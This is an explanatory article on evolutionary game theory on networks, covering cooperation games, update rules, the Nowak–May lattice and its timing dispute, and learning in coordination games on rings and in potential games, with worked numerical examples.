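# Evolutionary games on graphs: how network structure changes cooperation and cycling

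## Games, networks and update rules

Evolutionary games on graphs model populations in which each player occupies a node of a network, plays a game with the players on neighbouring nodes, and occasionally changes strategy, usually by copying a neighbour who has done well. In biology, the payoff represents reproductive success, and a change of strategy means that a player has died and been replaced by a neighbour's offspring. Economists and sociologists use the same mathematics to model learning. This is a branch of evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price started in 1973. The subject later attracted many physicists, because a lattice of players copying one another behaves much like a magnet. Much of the work concerns whether cooperation can survive among players who copy success, and how far that depends on who is next to whom.

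### Why cooperation needs explaining

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both earn R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

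In a well-mixed population, every player is equally likely to meet every other. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. The defector earns 1 + x more, which is positive for every possible x.

To turn this gap into a forecast, theorists use the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978:

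dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of players using strategy i, fᵢ is their average payoff and φ is the population's average payoff. A strategy that earns more than the average spreads, and one that earns less shrinks. Suppose 90% of players cooperate. Cooperators earn 2.7, defectors earn 4.6 and the population average is 2.89, so the share of cooperators changes at a rate of 0.9 × (2.7 − 2.89), or about −0.17 per unit of time. At 50% the rate is −0.375. The decline never reverses. As players copy the more successful strategy, the average payoff falls from 3, when everyone cooperates, towards 1, when everyone defects.

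Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind this argument: the population is infinitely large, players meet at random, there is no mutation, and strategies grow in proportion to differences in payoff. A network removes the assumption of random meetings. A cooperator whose neighbours mostly cooperate no longer faces the population average, and it may earn a higher payoff than a defector who lives among defectors. This support is called network reciprocity (or spatial reciprocity). Whether it is strong enough to sustain cooperation depends on the game, the network and the way players update, so all three need exact definitions.

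### The games

Each payoff in the table goes to the player whose choice comes first in the column heading. The last column gives the replicator equation's prediction for a well-mixed population.

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Cooperator meets defector (S) | Defector meets cooperator (T) | Both defect (P) | Well-mixed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 | T, above 1 | 0 | All defect |
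| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 | All defect |
| Snowdrift (example) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Half cooperate |
| Stag hunt (example) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | All cooperate from a start above one half, all defect from a start below it |

The weak prisoner's dilemma is popular in simulations because T is its only parameter. It is called "weak" because cooperators and defectors both earn nothing against a defector. In a well-mixed population, defectors earn (T − 1)x more than cooperators, where x is the fraction of cooperators. This difference shrinks as cooperators become rare, so the cooperators' decline slows but never stops.

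In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, where b is larger than c. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive b, so defectors' average payoff is higher by c, whatever the proportion of cooperators. Much of the later theory is about networks on which this difference also depends on b.

Snowdrift is named after two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. In the table, getting home adds 1.5 to a driver's payoff and clearing the road subtracts 1, or 0.5 each if both shovel. Each driver does best when only the other shovels, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so S is greater than P. Each strategy therefore does better than the other when it is rare, and the population settles at a mixture of the two. With R = 1 and P = 0, the share of cooperators in that mixture is S/(S + T − 1). Games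 with this structure are also called hawk-dove or chicken.

The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each does best by doing what the other does. The mixed point still exists, but it is now a threshold. Cooperators earn more and take over if their share of the population starts above it, and they die out if it starts below. The well-mixed theory therefore predicts a different outcome for each of the three games, and cooperation always dies out only in the prisoner's dilemma.

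Rock-paper-scissors, which has no cooperators, is the simplest case of cyclic dominance, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first.

| | Meets rock | Meets paper | Meets scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock earns | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper earns | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors earns | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A population with one third of each strategy stays as it is. Since one player's win is another's loss, the average payoff φ is always zero, and the growth rate of rock is the share of scissors minus the share of paper. The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. A population that starts from any other mixture therefore follows a closed loop around the equal mixture forever, without settling down or losing a strategy.

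That result is fragile. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) compares three kinds of dynamics for a variant in which a win pays only 0.55 and a loss still costs 1. Under the replicator equation, the population moves away from the balanced point. If players instead switch to the best reply to the current mixture, the shares settle into a fixed cycle. If they choose the best reply with some random error, the cycling dies out above a critical noise level of about 0.07, and the three strategies coexist at equal shares. With three strategies, then, the update rule can change the outcome even in a well-mixed population. Roca and colleagues remark that it generally does not, which is a fair summary for two strategies.

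### The networks

Degree and clustering describe most of what matters about a network here. The degree k of a node is its number of neighbours. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other, so it measures how common triangles are in the network. A player usually plays every neighbour once per round and adds up the payoffs. Players can play on one network and copy strategies on another, but most studies use a single network for both.

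The square lattice is a grid of players, normally with opposite edges joined so that nobody sits on a border. If each player is linked only to the four nearest players, the network contains no triangles. Adding diagonal links gives each player eight neighbours, and 12 of the 28 possible pairs among them are themselves linked, so the clustering coefficient is about 0.43. Two papers that both use a square lattice may therefore be studying quite different networks.

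In a random regular graph, every node has the same degree, but the links are random. Short loops become vanishingly rare as the network grows, so the surroundings of any node look like a branching tree. Comparing such a graph with a lattice of the same degree separates the effect of spatial arrangement from the effect of having few partners.

Small-world networks lie between regular lattices and random graphs. In 1998, Watts and Strogatz started with a ring in which each node is linked to its nearest few nodes, then moved one end of a fraction of the links to random nodes. Rewiring about 1% of the links brings the typical distance between two nodes close to that of a random network and leaves most triangles intact. For 10,000 nodes with four neighbours each, the typical distance is of the order of 100 steps on a square lattice and about seven on a random graph. Szabó and Fáth describe a version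 that starts from the square lattice and rewires it without changing any node's degree.

In a scale-free network, most nodes have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. The share of nodes with degree k falls off as a power of k, typically with an exponent between 2 and 3. Barabási and Albert's 1999 model grows such a network one node at a time. Each new node forms m links, preferentially to nodes that already have many, which gives an average degree of 2m, an exponent of 3 and almost no triangles once the network is large. In the 2001 variant by Dorogovtsev and colleagues, each new node links to both ends of an existing link, which creates a triangle and keeps clustering near 0.5.

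Adding the same constant to every payoff affects how players on a scale-free network compare with their neighbours, because a hub with 50 neighbours collects the constant 50 times, whereas it has no effect on these comparisons when all players have the same degree. A result about hubs may therefore depend on where the modeller set the zero of the payoff scale.

The complete graph, in which every player is linked to every other, is the opposite extreme and is equivalent to a well-mixed population. In a large population, the same is true of a model where each player has only four partners but draws new ones at random every round. Cooperators can build up a neighbourhood of their own only if partners stay the same from round to round, so having few partners is evidently not enough to escape the well-mixed result.

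A stag hunt simulated by Roca and colleagues illustrates the size of the effect. With R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, cooperators in a well-mixed population need a starting share above 65% to win. On a lattice where each player had eight neighbours, a population that started with 50% cooperators, placed at random, ended up all cooperating. Isolated cooperators disappeared in the first steps, while those that started in dense patches survived and spread outwards. The simulation used the update rule that reproduces the replicator equation in a well-mixed population, so the difference is due to the lattice.

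### The update rules

An update rule fixes when a player changes strategy and which strategy it takes. These are the ones that recur in the literature.

| Rule | One update |
|---|---|
| Imitate the best | The player takes the strategy of the highest earner among its neighbours and itself. |
| Proportional imitation | The player looks at one random neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the player copies it with a probability proportional to the gap. Otherwise nothing happens. |
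| Pairwise comparison | The player looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the neighbour's payoff relative to its own. |
| Fermi rule | A pairwise comparison in which the probability of copying is 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]). |
| Death-birth | A random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty node in proportion to their fitness. |
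| Birth-death | A player from the whole population reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. |
| Smoothed best response (logit) | The player works out what each strategy would earn against its neighbours' present strategies, and picks each one with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/K). |

The K in the Fermi and logit rules is the noise. When K is close to zero, a player using the Fermi rule copies any neighbour who earned more and ignores any who earned less. When K is very large, the player copies a neighbour with probability close to one half, whatever either of them earned. Biologists usually refer to the inverse of noise, the strength of selection. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, write fitness as exp(β × payoff), where β is the strength of selection. For small β this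 is close to 1 + β × payoff, so payoffs change the chance of being copied only slightly. Most of the exact mathematical results are for this limit, called weak selection.

In a large, well-mixed population, proportional imitation leads to the replicator equation. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a fraction x(1 − x) of updates involve a cooperator looking at a defector. The cooperator then copies the defector at a rate proportional to the defector's payoff lead. Cooperation therefore falls at a rate proportional to x(1 − x) times that lead, which is the replicator equation for two strategies. When this rule is used on a network, any departure from the well-mixed outcome comes from the network. With any other rule, both the network and the update rule differ from the replicator model.

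Death-birth and birth-death updating differ in the order of events, which determines who competes with whom. Under death-birth, only the dead player's neighbours compete to fill the vacancy. Under birth-death, the whole population competes to reproduce, and helping a neighbour can harm the helper. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) attributes the failure of cooperation under this rule to the fact that a neighbour who receives help becomes more likely to replace the helper.

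Papers also do not always use the same names for these rules. Roca and colleagues use "death-birth" for a rule in which the player competes with its neighbours for its own node, which other authors call imitation. In the table's version of death-birth, the dying player's own success does not affect who takes the node.

### One update, worked through

In an example network of six players, players 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, players 4, 5 and 6 form another, and links join 1 to 4, 2 to 5 and 3 to 6, so everyone has three neighbours. Players 1 and 4 defect and the other four cooperate. They play the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5.

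Players 1 and 4 each meet two cooperators and one defector and earn 1.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 3. Each cooperator also meets two cooperators and one defector but earns 2. Player 1 updates next.

If the rule is to imitate the best, player 1 compares its own payoff of 3 with its neighbours' 2, 2 and 3. Players 1 and 4 earn the most and both defect, so player 1 is certain to keep defecting.

Under death-birth updating, with fitness equal to payoff, player 1 dies and its payoff of 3 no longer matters. Players 2 and 3, who cooperate, compete for the empty node with a fitness of 2 each, and player 4, who defects, competes with a fitness of 3. The chance that a cooperator takes over the node is (2 + 2)/7, or about 57%.

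So with the same neighbours and payoffs, the same player is certain to defect next under one rule and more likely than not to cooperate under the other. The remaining rules fall between these two. Under proportional imitation, player 1 keeps defecting because no neighbour earned more. The Fermi rule gives an 18% chance of a switch to cooperation with K = 1, but only about 1 in 33,000 with K = 0.1. The logit rule with K = 1 gives a 27% chance of cooperation.

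One step on six nodes doesn't show what happens in the long run, but the update rule also matters in large populations. Ohtsuki and Nowak showed in 2006 that, for regular networks and weak selection, the effect of the network is equivalent to adding a correction to the payoff matrix, and that this correction differs between death-birth and birth-death. Pairwise comparison has the same correction as birth-death, according to *Evolution of trust in structured populations* (2023). A claim that "networks favour cooperation" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the update rule.

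### Timing

The rules in the table describe how one player updates, but not when the others do. In simultaneous updating, all players update together using the same round of payoffs, as in a species with one breeding season a year. In one-at-a-time updating (the survey's term is random sequential), a single random player updates and payoffs adjust before another player updates. Researchers usually define one generation as N single updates, where N is the number of players.

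On the six-node network, simultaneous imitation of the best eliminates cooperation in one step, because each of the four cooperators is next to a defector who earned 3 and therefore switches. When players update one at a time, the same change takes at least four updates, and each player responds to payoffs that earlier moves have already altered. In intermediate schemes, each player updates with some probability in each step. A probability of 1 gives simultaneous updating, and as the probability approaches zero, the scheme approaches one-at-a-time updating.

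Another time scale is the number of games played between updates, which most models set without comment. The replicator equation assumes this number is very large. Roca and colleagues tested a well-mixed snowdrift game with R = 1, S = 0.2, T = 1.8 and P = 0.01, for which the equation predicts a stable mixture with 19% cooperators. With many games per update, the finite population stayed near that mixture for a time that grew exponentially with population size. With a single game before each reproduction, the mixture collapsed and defectors took over in a time proportional to the number of players. Reproduction then depends on chance in a single encounter, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets the highest payoff.

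### Copying and innovation

All the rules in the table except the logit rule are forms of copying, if an offspring counts as a copy of its parent. Copying cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses, so once the six players all defect, they defect forever. A state that the population can never leave is called an absorbing state, and a finite population of cooperators and defectors has two of them, all-cooperate and all-defect. The population eventually reaches one of them by chance, though in a large population this can take longer than any computer can simulate. Theorists of small populations therefore study the fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population.

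An innovative update rule can bring back a strategy that has died out. Under the logit rule, for example, a player considers every strategy the game allows, including those it has never seen. Random mutation and Q-learning have a similar effect. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method from computer science in which each player keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each of its own actions.

Innovation protects cooperators from extinction, but in the donation game it also removes the help they get from the network. A logit player with k neighbours compares cooperating with defecting against the same neighbours. Cooperating earns kc less whatever those neighbours do, so the player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(kc/K)). With four neighbours and c = K = 1, that is 1.8%, whatever the network's structure. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators does well, but it would do better by defecting,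 so the cluster's success doesn't make a logit player more likely to cooperate. Network reciprocity in this game works through copying, because a copier judges a strategy by what it earned for the neighbour who used it.

### The 2007 survey

Szabó and Fáth, two physicists in Budapest, wrote their survey as a tutorial for other physicists, and it is still a good overview of the field as of 2007. After introducing games, dynamics and networks, they cover three classes of models in detail: the prisoner's dilemma, rock-paper-scissors, and competing associations, in which groups of strategies protect one another and compete as blocs. The survey followed 15 years of computer experiments, which had begun with Martin Nowak and Robert May's lattice simulations of 1992, and appeared when the exact theory was just getting started. Wang and colleagues describe how that theory developed from the pair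 approximation of 2006, a calculation that tracks neighbouring pairs and ignores larger patterns, to the exact methods of the following decade. Szabó and Fáth worked mainly with large simulations and successively refined approximations, and they complained that the variety of update rules and parameters made systematic study hard. Newer mathematics has replaced some of their results under weak selection. But when payoffs weigh heavily in each decision, as they do in most of the survey's models, exact solutions are still feasible only for special networks such as stars, and simulation remains the main source of evidence.

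## Nowak and May's lattice and the dispute over simultaneous updating, 1992 to 1994

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May published a computer model in *Nature* in which cooperators survived indefinitely among defectors, even though the players had no memory. Earlier explanations of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had mostly relied on players who meet repeatedly and respond to what happened in previous encounters. In the new model, each player either always cooperated or always defected, and the cooperators' only advantage was that they interacted with one another.

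The players occupy a square lattice and play the weak prisoner's dilemma with their eight nearest neighbours, including those on the diagonals. They all update simultaneously by imitating the best. In their best-known runs, Nowak and May also had each player play one game against itself, which earns a cooperator one extra point and a defector nothing. They thought this reasonable if a site holds an organised group rather than a single individual. This self-interaction shifts most of the model's thresholds, so many of the numbers below are given both with and without it.

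The model is deterministic once the starting pattern is set. A player's next strategy depends on the 5 × 5 block around it, because its neighbours' payoffs depend on their own neighbours. Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games* that a full table of rules for such a block would need 2²⁵ entries, or about 34 million. The equivalent table for Conway's Game of Life, the best-known model of this kind, has 512.

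### What the patterns look like

Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, shows runs without self-play on a 100 × 100 lattice whose opposite edges join. At T = 1.10, most players cooperate, and the defectors survive in isolated lines, plus a few single defectors that repeatedly grow into a block of nine and shrink back. At 1.35, the lines have joined into a pulsating network. At 1.55, the network is irregular but static, and cooperators are still in the majority.

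When the temptation to defect is slightly below 1.65, the lattice is static and most players cooperate. At 1.65, clusters of cooperators constantly grow, collide and break up, yet the share of cooperators stays very close to 30%. At 1.70, the lattice is static again, with a few clusters of cooperators among the defectors.

With self-play, the pattern of cooperators and defectors keeps changing when T is between 1.8 and 2, and Nowak and May found the pictures that made their paper famous in this range. They placed a single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators. Because the rules treat all four directions alike, the invasion stays symmetrical and produces a long sequence of patterns that resemble Persian carpets or rose windows. Nowak and May called them evolutionary kaleidoscopes. From a random start, the pattern is asymmetrical and looks chaotic, but the share of cooperators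 fluctuates around the same value, about 0.318.

### Fronts and corners

Most of this follows from counting neighbours. Take a straight front without self-play, with cooperators filling everything below a horizontal line and defectors everything above it. Szabó and Fáth give the payoffs row by row:

| Row | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Defectors further back | 0 |
| Defectors on the edge | 3T |
| Cooperators on the edge | 5 |
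| Cooperators further back | 8 |

A defector at the front has three cooperating neighbors, each earning 5, and switches if 5 is more than 3T. Cooperators therefore advance when T is below 5/3. A cooperator at the front has defecting neighbors earning 3T and cooperating neighbors behind it earning 8, so it switches only if T is above 8/3. Between 5/3 and 8/3 the front doesn't move. The thresholds are far apart because cooperators at the front can copy the successful cooperators behind them, while defectors behind the front have nobody to exploit and earn nothing.

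A defector does better at the corner of a large square block of defectors, where it touches five cooperators and earns 5T. The cooperators around that corner have cooperating neighbours that earn 8, so the block expands at the corner when 5T > 8, or T > 8/5. Self-play adds one point to every cooperator's score and moves the thresholds as follows.

| Event | Without self-play | With self-play |
|---|---|---|
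| A lone defector converts its eight neighbours | T > 1 | T > 9/8 |
| A 2 × 2 block of cooperators grows among defectors | T < 3/2 | T < 2 |
| A large block of defectors grows at its corners | T > 8/5 | T > 9/5 |
| Cooperators advance across a straight front | T < 5/3 | T < 2 |
| Defectors advance across a straight front | T > 8/3 | T > 3 |

A lone cooperator earns nothing from its neighbours and disappears in one step for any of these temptation values, so cooperators can only invade as a group.

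The thresholds are all ratios of whole numbers because a cooperator's total is a whole number and a defector's total is a whole number times T. Changing T can alter who earns more only when T passes a value at which a defector's total can equal a cooperator's. Without self-play there are ten such values between 1 and 2, starting with 8/7 and ending with 7/4. (Nowak also lists 9/5, but a cooperator can earn 9 only by playing itself.) Between neighbouring thresholds the value of T has no effect, and as Kolotev and colleagues note, the same starting pattern leads to exactly the same history. With self-play, for example, runs at T = 1.81 and T = 1.99 from the same starting pattern are identical in every round.

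### The window where both sides keep invading

Without self-play, defectors gain at corners when the temptation payoff b is above 8/5, and cooperators gain along straight fronts when b is below 5/3. Both happen only when b is between 8/5 and 5/3. With self-play, the range is 9/5 to 2. Within these ranges, a block of defectors that grows at its corners develops long straight sides, where it loses ground, and the advancing cooperators leave irregular edges, where defectors gain.

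Nowak and May used this to estimate the share of cooperators. When the invasion starts from one defector, the invaded area is a closed square whenever the number of generations is a power of two. It then grows at the corners and erodes along the sides until it is a square again when the number of generations has doubled. If s is the fraction of the way from one square to the next, cooperators hold roughly 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)² of the area. Averaged over s from 0 to 1, this share is 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. Nowak and May regarded this as a crude approximation and could not explain why it also fits the chaotic patterns that grow from random starts. Kolotev and colleagues averaged 25 random starts for each value of T and found that the share fell from between 0.7 and 0.9 just below T = 9/5 to about 0.3 just above it, which agrees well with the estimate.

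They also found that the total length of the boundary between the two strategies grows in proportion to the area of the lattice, on both sides of the threshold, and they described the boundary as a space-filling fractal. The boundaries between squares on a chessboard grow in the same way, so the finding may show little more than that boundaries occur throughout the lattice.

Outside the window, the long-run share of cooperators depends on the starting pattern. Below 8/5 only clusters of cooperators can keep growing, and above 5/3 only clusters of defectors can. The winning side spreads until its fronts meet each other or obstacles that neither side can move. The pattern then freezes or repeats a short cycle, with the survivors still near their random starting positions. Inside the window, constant invasion in both directions erases the traces of the starting pattern.

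The difference is largest when cooperators begin as a small minority. For T between 5/3 and 8/3, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors can survive but not grow. A 100 × 100 lattice with half its players randomly chosen to cooperate should contain about 20 such blocks. If only a tenth cooperate, the chance of finding one is about 1 in 100,000. Szabó and Fáth show that repeated runs on a lattice of a million sites gave sharply different results when the starting share of cooperators was low.

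### Huberman and Glance's objection

Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance, of Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, thought the result came from the computer program and not from the spatial structure. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), they argued that natural social systems seldom have a global clock that makes everyone act at once. People and animals act at different times, on information that may be old or wrong. A simulation of such a system should therefore update one player at a time and hold the rest fixed.

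They repeated the kaleidoscope experiment with the same 99 × 99 lattice, fixed boundaries, self-play and a single defector in the middle. They did not state the value of T, but the kaleidoscope appears only when T is between 9/5 and 2. With simultaneous updating, they reproduced Nowak and May's pattern at generation 217. When they updated players one at a time, still by imitating the best, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. They reported the same outcome from any start that contained at least one defector.

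A straight front at T = 1.85 shows why the timing of updates matters. With self-play, cooperators on the edge earn 6 and defectors on the edge earn 5.55. When everyone updates together, the whole front row of defectors switches at once, and the front moves up one row and stays straight. If only one of those defectors updates, it becomes a cooperator, and the defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three. They earn 7.4, more than the 7 earned by the best-paid cooperator they can see, so they remain defectors. The new cooperator faces the same comparison and switches back at its next update, so the front does not advance. Wherever a boundary becomes ragged enough for a defector to touch five cooperators, that defector earns 9.25, which is more than the maximum of 9 that a cooperator can earn.

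So cooperators in this regime can advance only along straight lines, which require simultaneous updating. Huberman and Glance were right about that dependence, and it means that the kaleidoscopes don't survive one-at-a-time updating and that 0.318 is not a universal constant. But their conclusion that defection is the dominant outcome under one-at-a-time updating covered much more of the parameter range than they tested. Their evidence came from a regime in which the temptation to defect is close to the highest that cooperators can withstand even with simultaneous updating.

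Huberman and Glance also tried a compromise in which players updated one at a time but responded to out-of-date scores. Cooperation returned, and it increased with the length of the delay. This result has received less attention than their main one, but it complicates their objection, because they considered delayed information typical of real societies.

### The reply of 1994

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May answered by running the model under a much wider range of conditions. They varied T, placed players at random points on a plane instead of on a grid, let less successful neighbours win a site with some probability, and updated players one at a time. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of T. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, Saif and Gade (2009) summarise that simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating give similar results for some values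 of T but different results between 1.8 and 2, the range Huberman and Glance had tested.

The reply also argued that simultaneous updating, with separate generations, is realistic for the many species in which a phase of interaction is followed by a phase of reproduction. Huberman and Glance had already granted that seasons can synchronise reproduction, so the disagreement was partly about which populations the model was meant to describe. The reply presented its results mainly as snapshots of the lattice, so it is hard to tell how much the change in timing reduced cooperation.

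In a simulation in Nowak's book, a 3 × 3 cluster of cooperators spreads through a population of defectors even though only one player updates at a time. The simulation uses T = 1.59 and excludes self-play. At this temptation, a defector at the corner of a large block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 7.95, just short of the 8 that a cooperator earns in the interior of a cluster, so defectors cannot advance at such corners. Where the boundary is ragged enough for a defector to touch six cooperators, it earns 9.54 and can still advance, but the cluster grows overall. The elaborate patterns are less robust than cooperation. With four neighbours, kaleidoscopes appear for T between 4/3 and 3/2. On a hexagonal lattice, cooperators survive in some ranges of T, but the patterns are more static, and Nowak knew of no game that produced spatial chaos on an irregular grid.

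### How much synchrony, and how much else

Neither side had asked what happens between the two extremes. Saif and Gade let each player update with probability p in every step and ran the model at T = 1.83 with self-play. On a 60 × 60 lattice, cooperators survived only if p was above about 0.9. Just below that value, they could last for a very long time before dying out, and their share dropped to zero in a jump rather than gradually. Annual plants might come close to 90% synchrony, but it is hard to think of a human population that would. The final outcome depended on p only for T between 1.8 and 2.

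The model's results were also sensitive to assumptions other than timing. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, reran the model at T = 1.85 on an 81 × 81 grid and changed one assumption at a time.

| Change at T = 1.85 | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | About 32% |
| Players pick a random strategy in 4% of updates | About 15% |
| Players pick a random strategy in 5% of updates | About 3%, nearly all of it from the random choices |
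| No self-play | None, apart from small clusters left over from a very cooperative start |
| One player updates at a time | None |
| Two defectors earn 0.1 each instead of 0 | None, apart from small clusters left over from a very cooperative start |

Payoffs at the boundary between cooperators and defectors explain two of these rows. Without self-play, T = 1.85 is above 5/3, so cooperators cannot advance. If mutual defection yields 0.1, a defector on the boundary gains another 0.6 from its five defecting neighbours and itself. Its total is then 6.15, more than the cooperators' 6, which stops their advance. The same happens at every T in the window. Nowak and May had reported that a small positive payoff for mutual defection made no qualitative difference, but in their most famous regime this holds only if the payoff is below 0.1.

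At T = 1.3, by contrast, more than half of the players cooperated in the long run, even when Izquierdo and colleagues made all these changes together, with random choices in 5% of updates, and started from only 25% cooperators. Network reciprocity is therefore not an artefact of simultaneous updating, although Nowak and May's use of simultaneous updating, self-play and their chosen payoffs allowed it to survive at higher temptations than it otherwise could.

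Wang and colleagues describe one-at-a-time updating, which Huberman and Glance had argued for, as the mainstream choice in later simulations. When physicists combined it with a noisy copying rule, they found that cooperators died out at a lower temptation than on Nowak and May's lattice.

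## Learning in coordination games with local interaction, 1993 to 2010

While Huberman and Glance were disputing the lattice results, several economists were studying local interaction with a different kind of player. Each player knows the game and chooses the best reply to what its partners are doing, rather than copying successful neighbours, but occasionally makes a mistake. The prisoner's dilemma is of little interest with such players, because defecting is always the best reply. The economists mostly studied coordination games, in which each player does best by matching its partner, as with technical standards or the side of the road to drive on. They wanted to know which of two stable conventions a population ends up with, and how long that takes.

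### Why the safer convention wins

Szabó and Fáth illustrate the theory with a stag hunt. Two stag hunters earn 5 each, and two hare hunters earn 4 each. If a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter earns nothing and the hare hunter earns 3. Everyone is better off when all hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer. Against a partner who is equally likely to do either, hare earns 3.5 on average and stag 2.5. Economists call the better reply to such a partner, here hare, the risk-dominant convention. Hare is the best reply once more than a third of a player's partners hunt hare.

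Without mistakes, a well-mixed population settles on one of two conventions, depending on where it starts, and stays there. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) added a small chance of a mistake in every round, so that the population can leave either convention. They worked out which states the population spends its time in as the chance of a mistake approaches zero. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time does not vanish in this limit.

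The population spends nearly all its time hunting hare because it takes more mistakes to leave that convention than to reach it. In a well-mixed population of 100, each player has 99 possible partners. If everyone hunts stag, 33 players must switch to hare by mistake before the others are willing to follow (at exactly 33 they are indifferent). Returning to stag takes 66 mistakes. If each mistake has a small probability ε, the first transition has a probability of order ε³³ and the second of order ε⁶⁶, which is vanishingly small by comparison. The same argument works for any two-strategy coordination game in a large enough population, because fewer than half the players need to make mistakes to establish the risk-dominant convention and more than half to overturn it.

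Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a different model, which Weidenholzer summarises in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (2010). Young's players belong to separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and respond to a random sample of recent plays.

The weakness of the result is the waiting time. Suppose everyone revises in every round and errs 1% of the time. With 10 players, three must err at once, which happens about once in 9,000 rounds. With 100 players, 33 must err at once, which happens about once in 10⁴⁰ rounds. Mailath and colleagues saw this problem and gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which independent experiments by individual typists will not displace within any reasonable time, even if a better layout exists. In a large well-mixed population, the starting point therefore decides the outcome over any practical period.

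### Players on a ring

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that the time play takes to reach its long-run equilibrium depends on who interacts with whom. In the model, players sit on a ring and interact only with those nearby.

In the stag hunt with one neighbour on each side, a stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour earns 0 + 5 = 5 but would earn 4 + 3 = 7 by hunting hare, so it switches. Two adjacent hare hunters therefore have no reason to switch back, and the players on either side join them. A ring of 100 players contains 100 adjacent pairs, so with a 1% error rate some pair errs together about once in 100 rounds. Their cluster then gains a player at each end every round and covers the ring in 49 more rounds, even without further mistakes. On a ring of 10,000 players, such pairs appear 100 times as often, so the typical player waits no longer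 to switch than on the smaller ring.

The table gives the fewest simultaneous mistakes that can move 100 players from one convention to the other.

| Network | From all stag to all hare | From all hare to all stag |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 33 | 66 |
| Ring, two neighbours each | 1 | At least 50 |
| Ring, eight neighbours each | 3 | At least 25 |

These minimum counts assume a favourable order of updates. With two neighbours, a lone hare hunter starts a takeover only if a neighbour revises before the hare hunter switches back. If each player has k neighbours, k/2 adjacent mistakes are always enough to let the risk-dominant convention spread, because the next player along then has half its neighbours in the cluster. According to Weidenholzer, the expected wait is at most of order 1/ε to the power k/2, whatever the population size.

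Bergin and Lipman objected that the well-mixed result assumes equally frequent mistakes in both conventions. In one of Weidenholzer's examples, 101 well-mixed players need 40 mistakes to reach the risk-dominant convention and 60 to leave it. If players err less often when they are satisfied, so that one mistake in the better-paid convention is as rare as two in the other, those 40 mistakes count as 80, and the model predicts the better-paid convention instead. On a large ring, the model still predicts the risk-dominant convention, because a handful of mistakes is enough to establish it, while the number needed to leave it grows with the population.

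Kim and Wong objected that adding a third strategy that no sensible player would use can also reverse the well-mixed prediction. If that strategy is damaging enough, a single player who tries it by mistake can make everyone else prefer the other convention. On a ring, the mistake affects only nearby players, and the risk-dominant convention then spreads back over them.

### The potential and the Ising model

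Lawrence Blume's 1993 model used smoothed best response (the logit rule) in place of a fixed error rate, so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. This change connects the subject to physics. A game on a network is a potential game if there is a single function V of the whole population's state that changes, whenever one player switches, by exactly the amount that player gains or loses. For this stag hunt,

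V = 4 × (links between two hare hunters) + 2 × (links between two stag hunters)

A player who switches from stag to hare gains 4 for each hare-hunting neighbour and loses 2 for each stag-hunting one, and V changes by the same total. Under logit updating, Szabó and Fáth show that the long-run probability of finding the population in state s is

P(s) = exp(V(s)/K) / (sum of exp(V/K) over all states)

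This follows from comparing two states that differ in one player's choice. When that player updates, a move from the first state to the second is exp(ΔV/K) times as likely as the reverse, where ΔV is the change in potential. If the second state is also exp(ΔV/K) times as common, moves in the two directions are equally frequent, so the probabilities of the states do not change.

In a small example with K = 1, three players stand in a line, so the middle player has two neighbours and the others have one each.

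| State | V | exp(V) | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hare | 8 | 2,981 | 94.3% |
| All stag | 4 | 54.6 | 1.7% |
| Hare in the middle and at one end (two states) | 4 | 54.6 each | 1.7% each |
| Hare at one end only (two states) | 2 | 7.4 each | 0.2% each |
| Hare at both ends only, or in the middle only | 0 | 1 each | 0.03% each |

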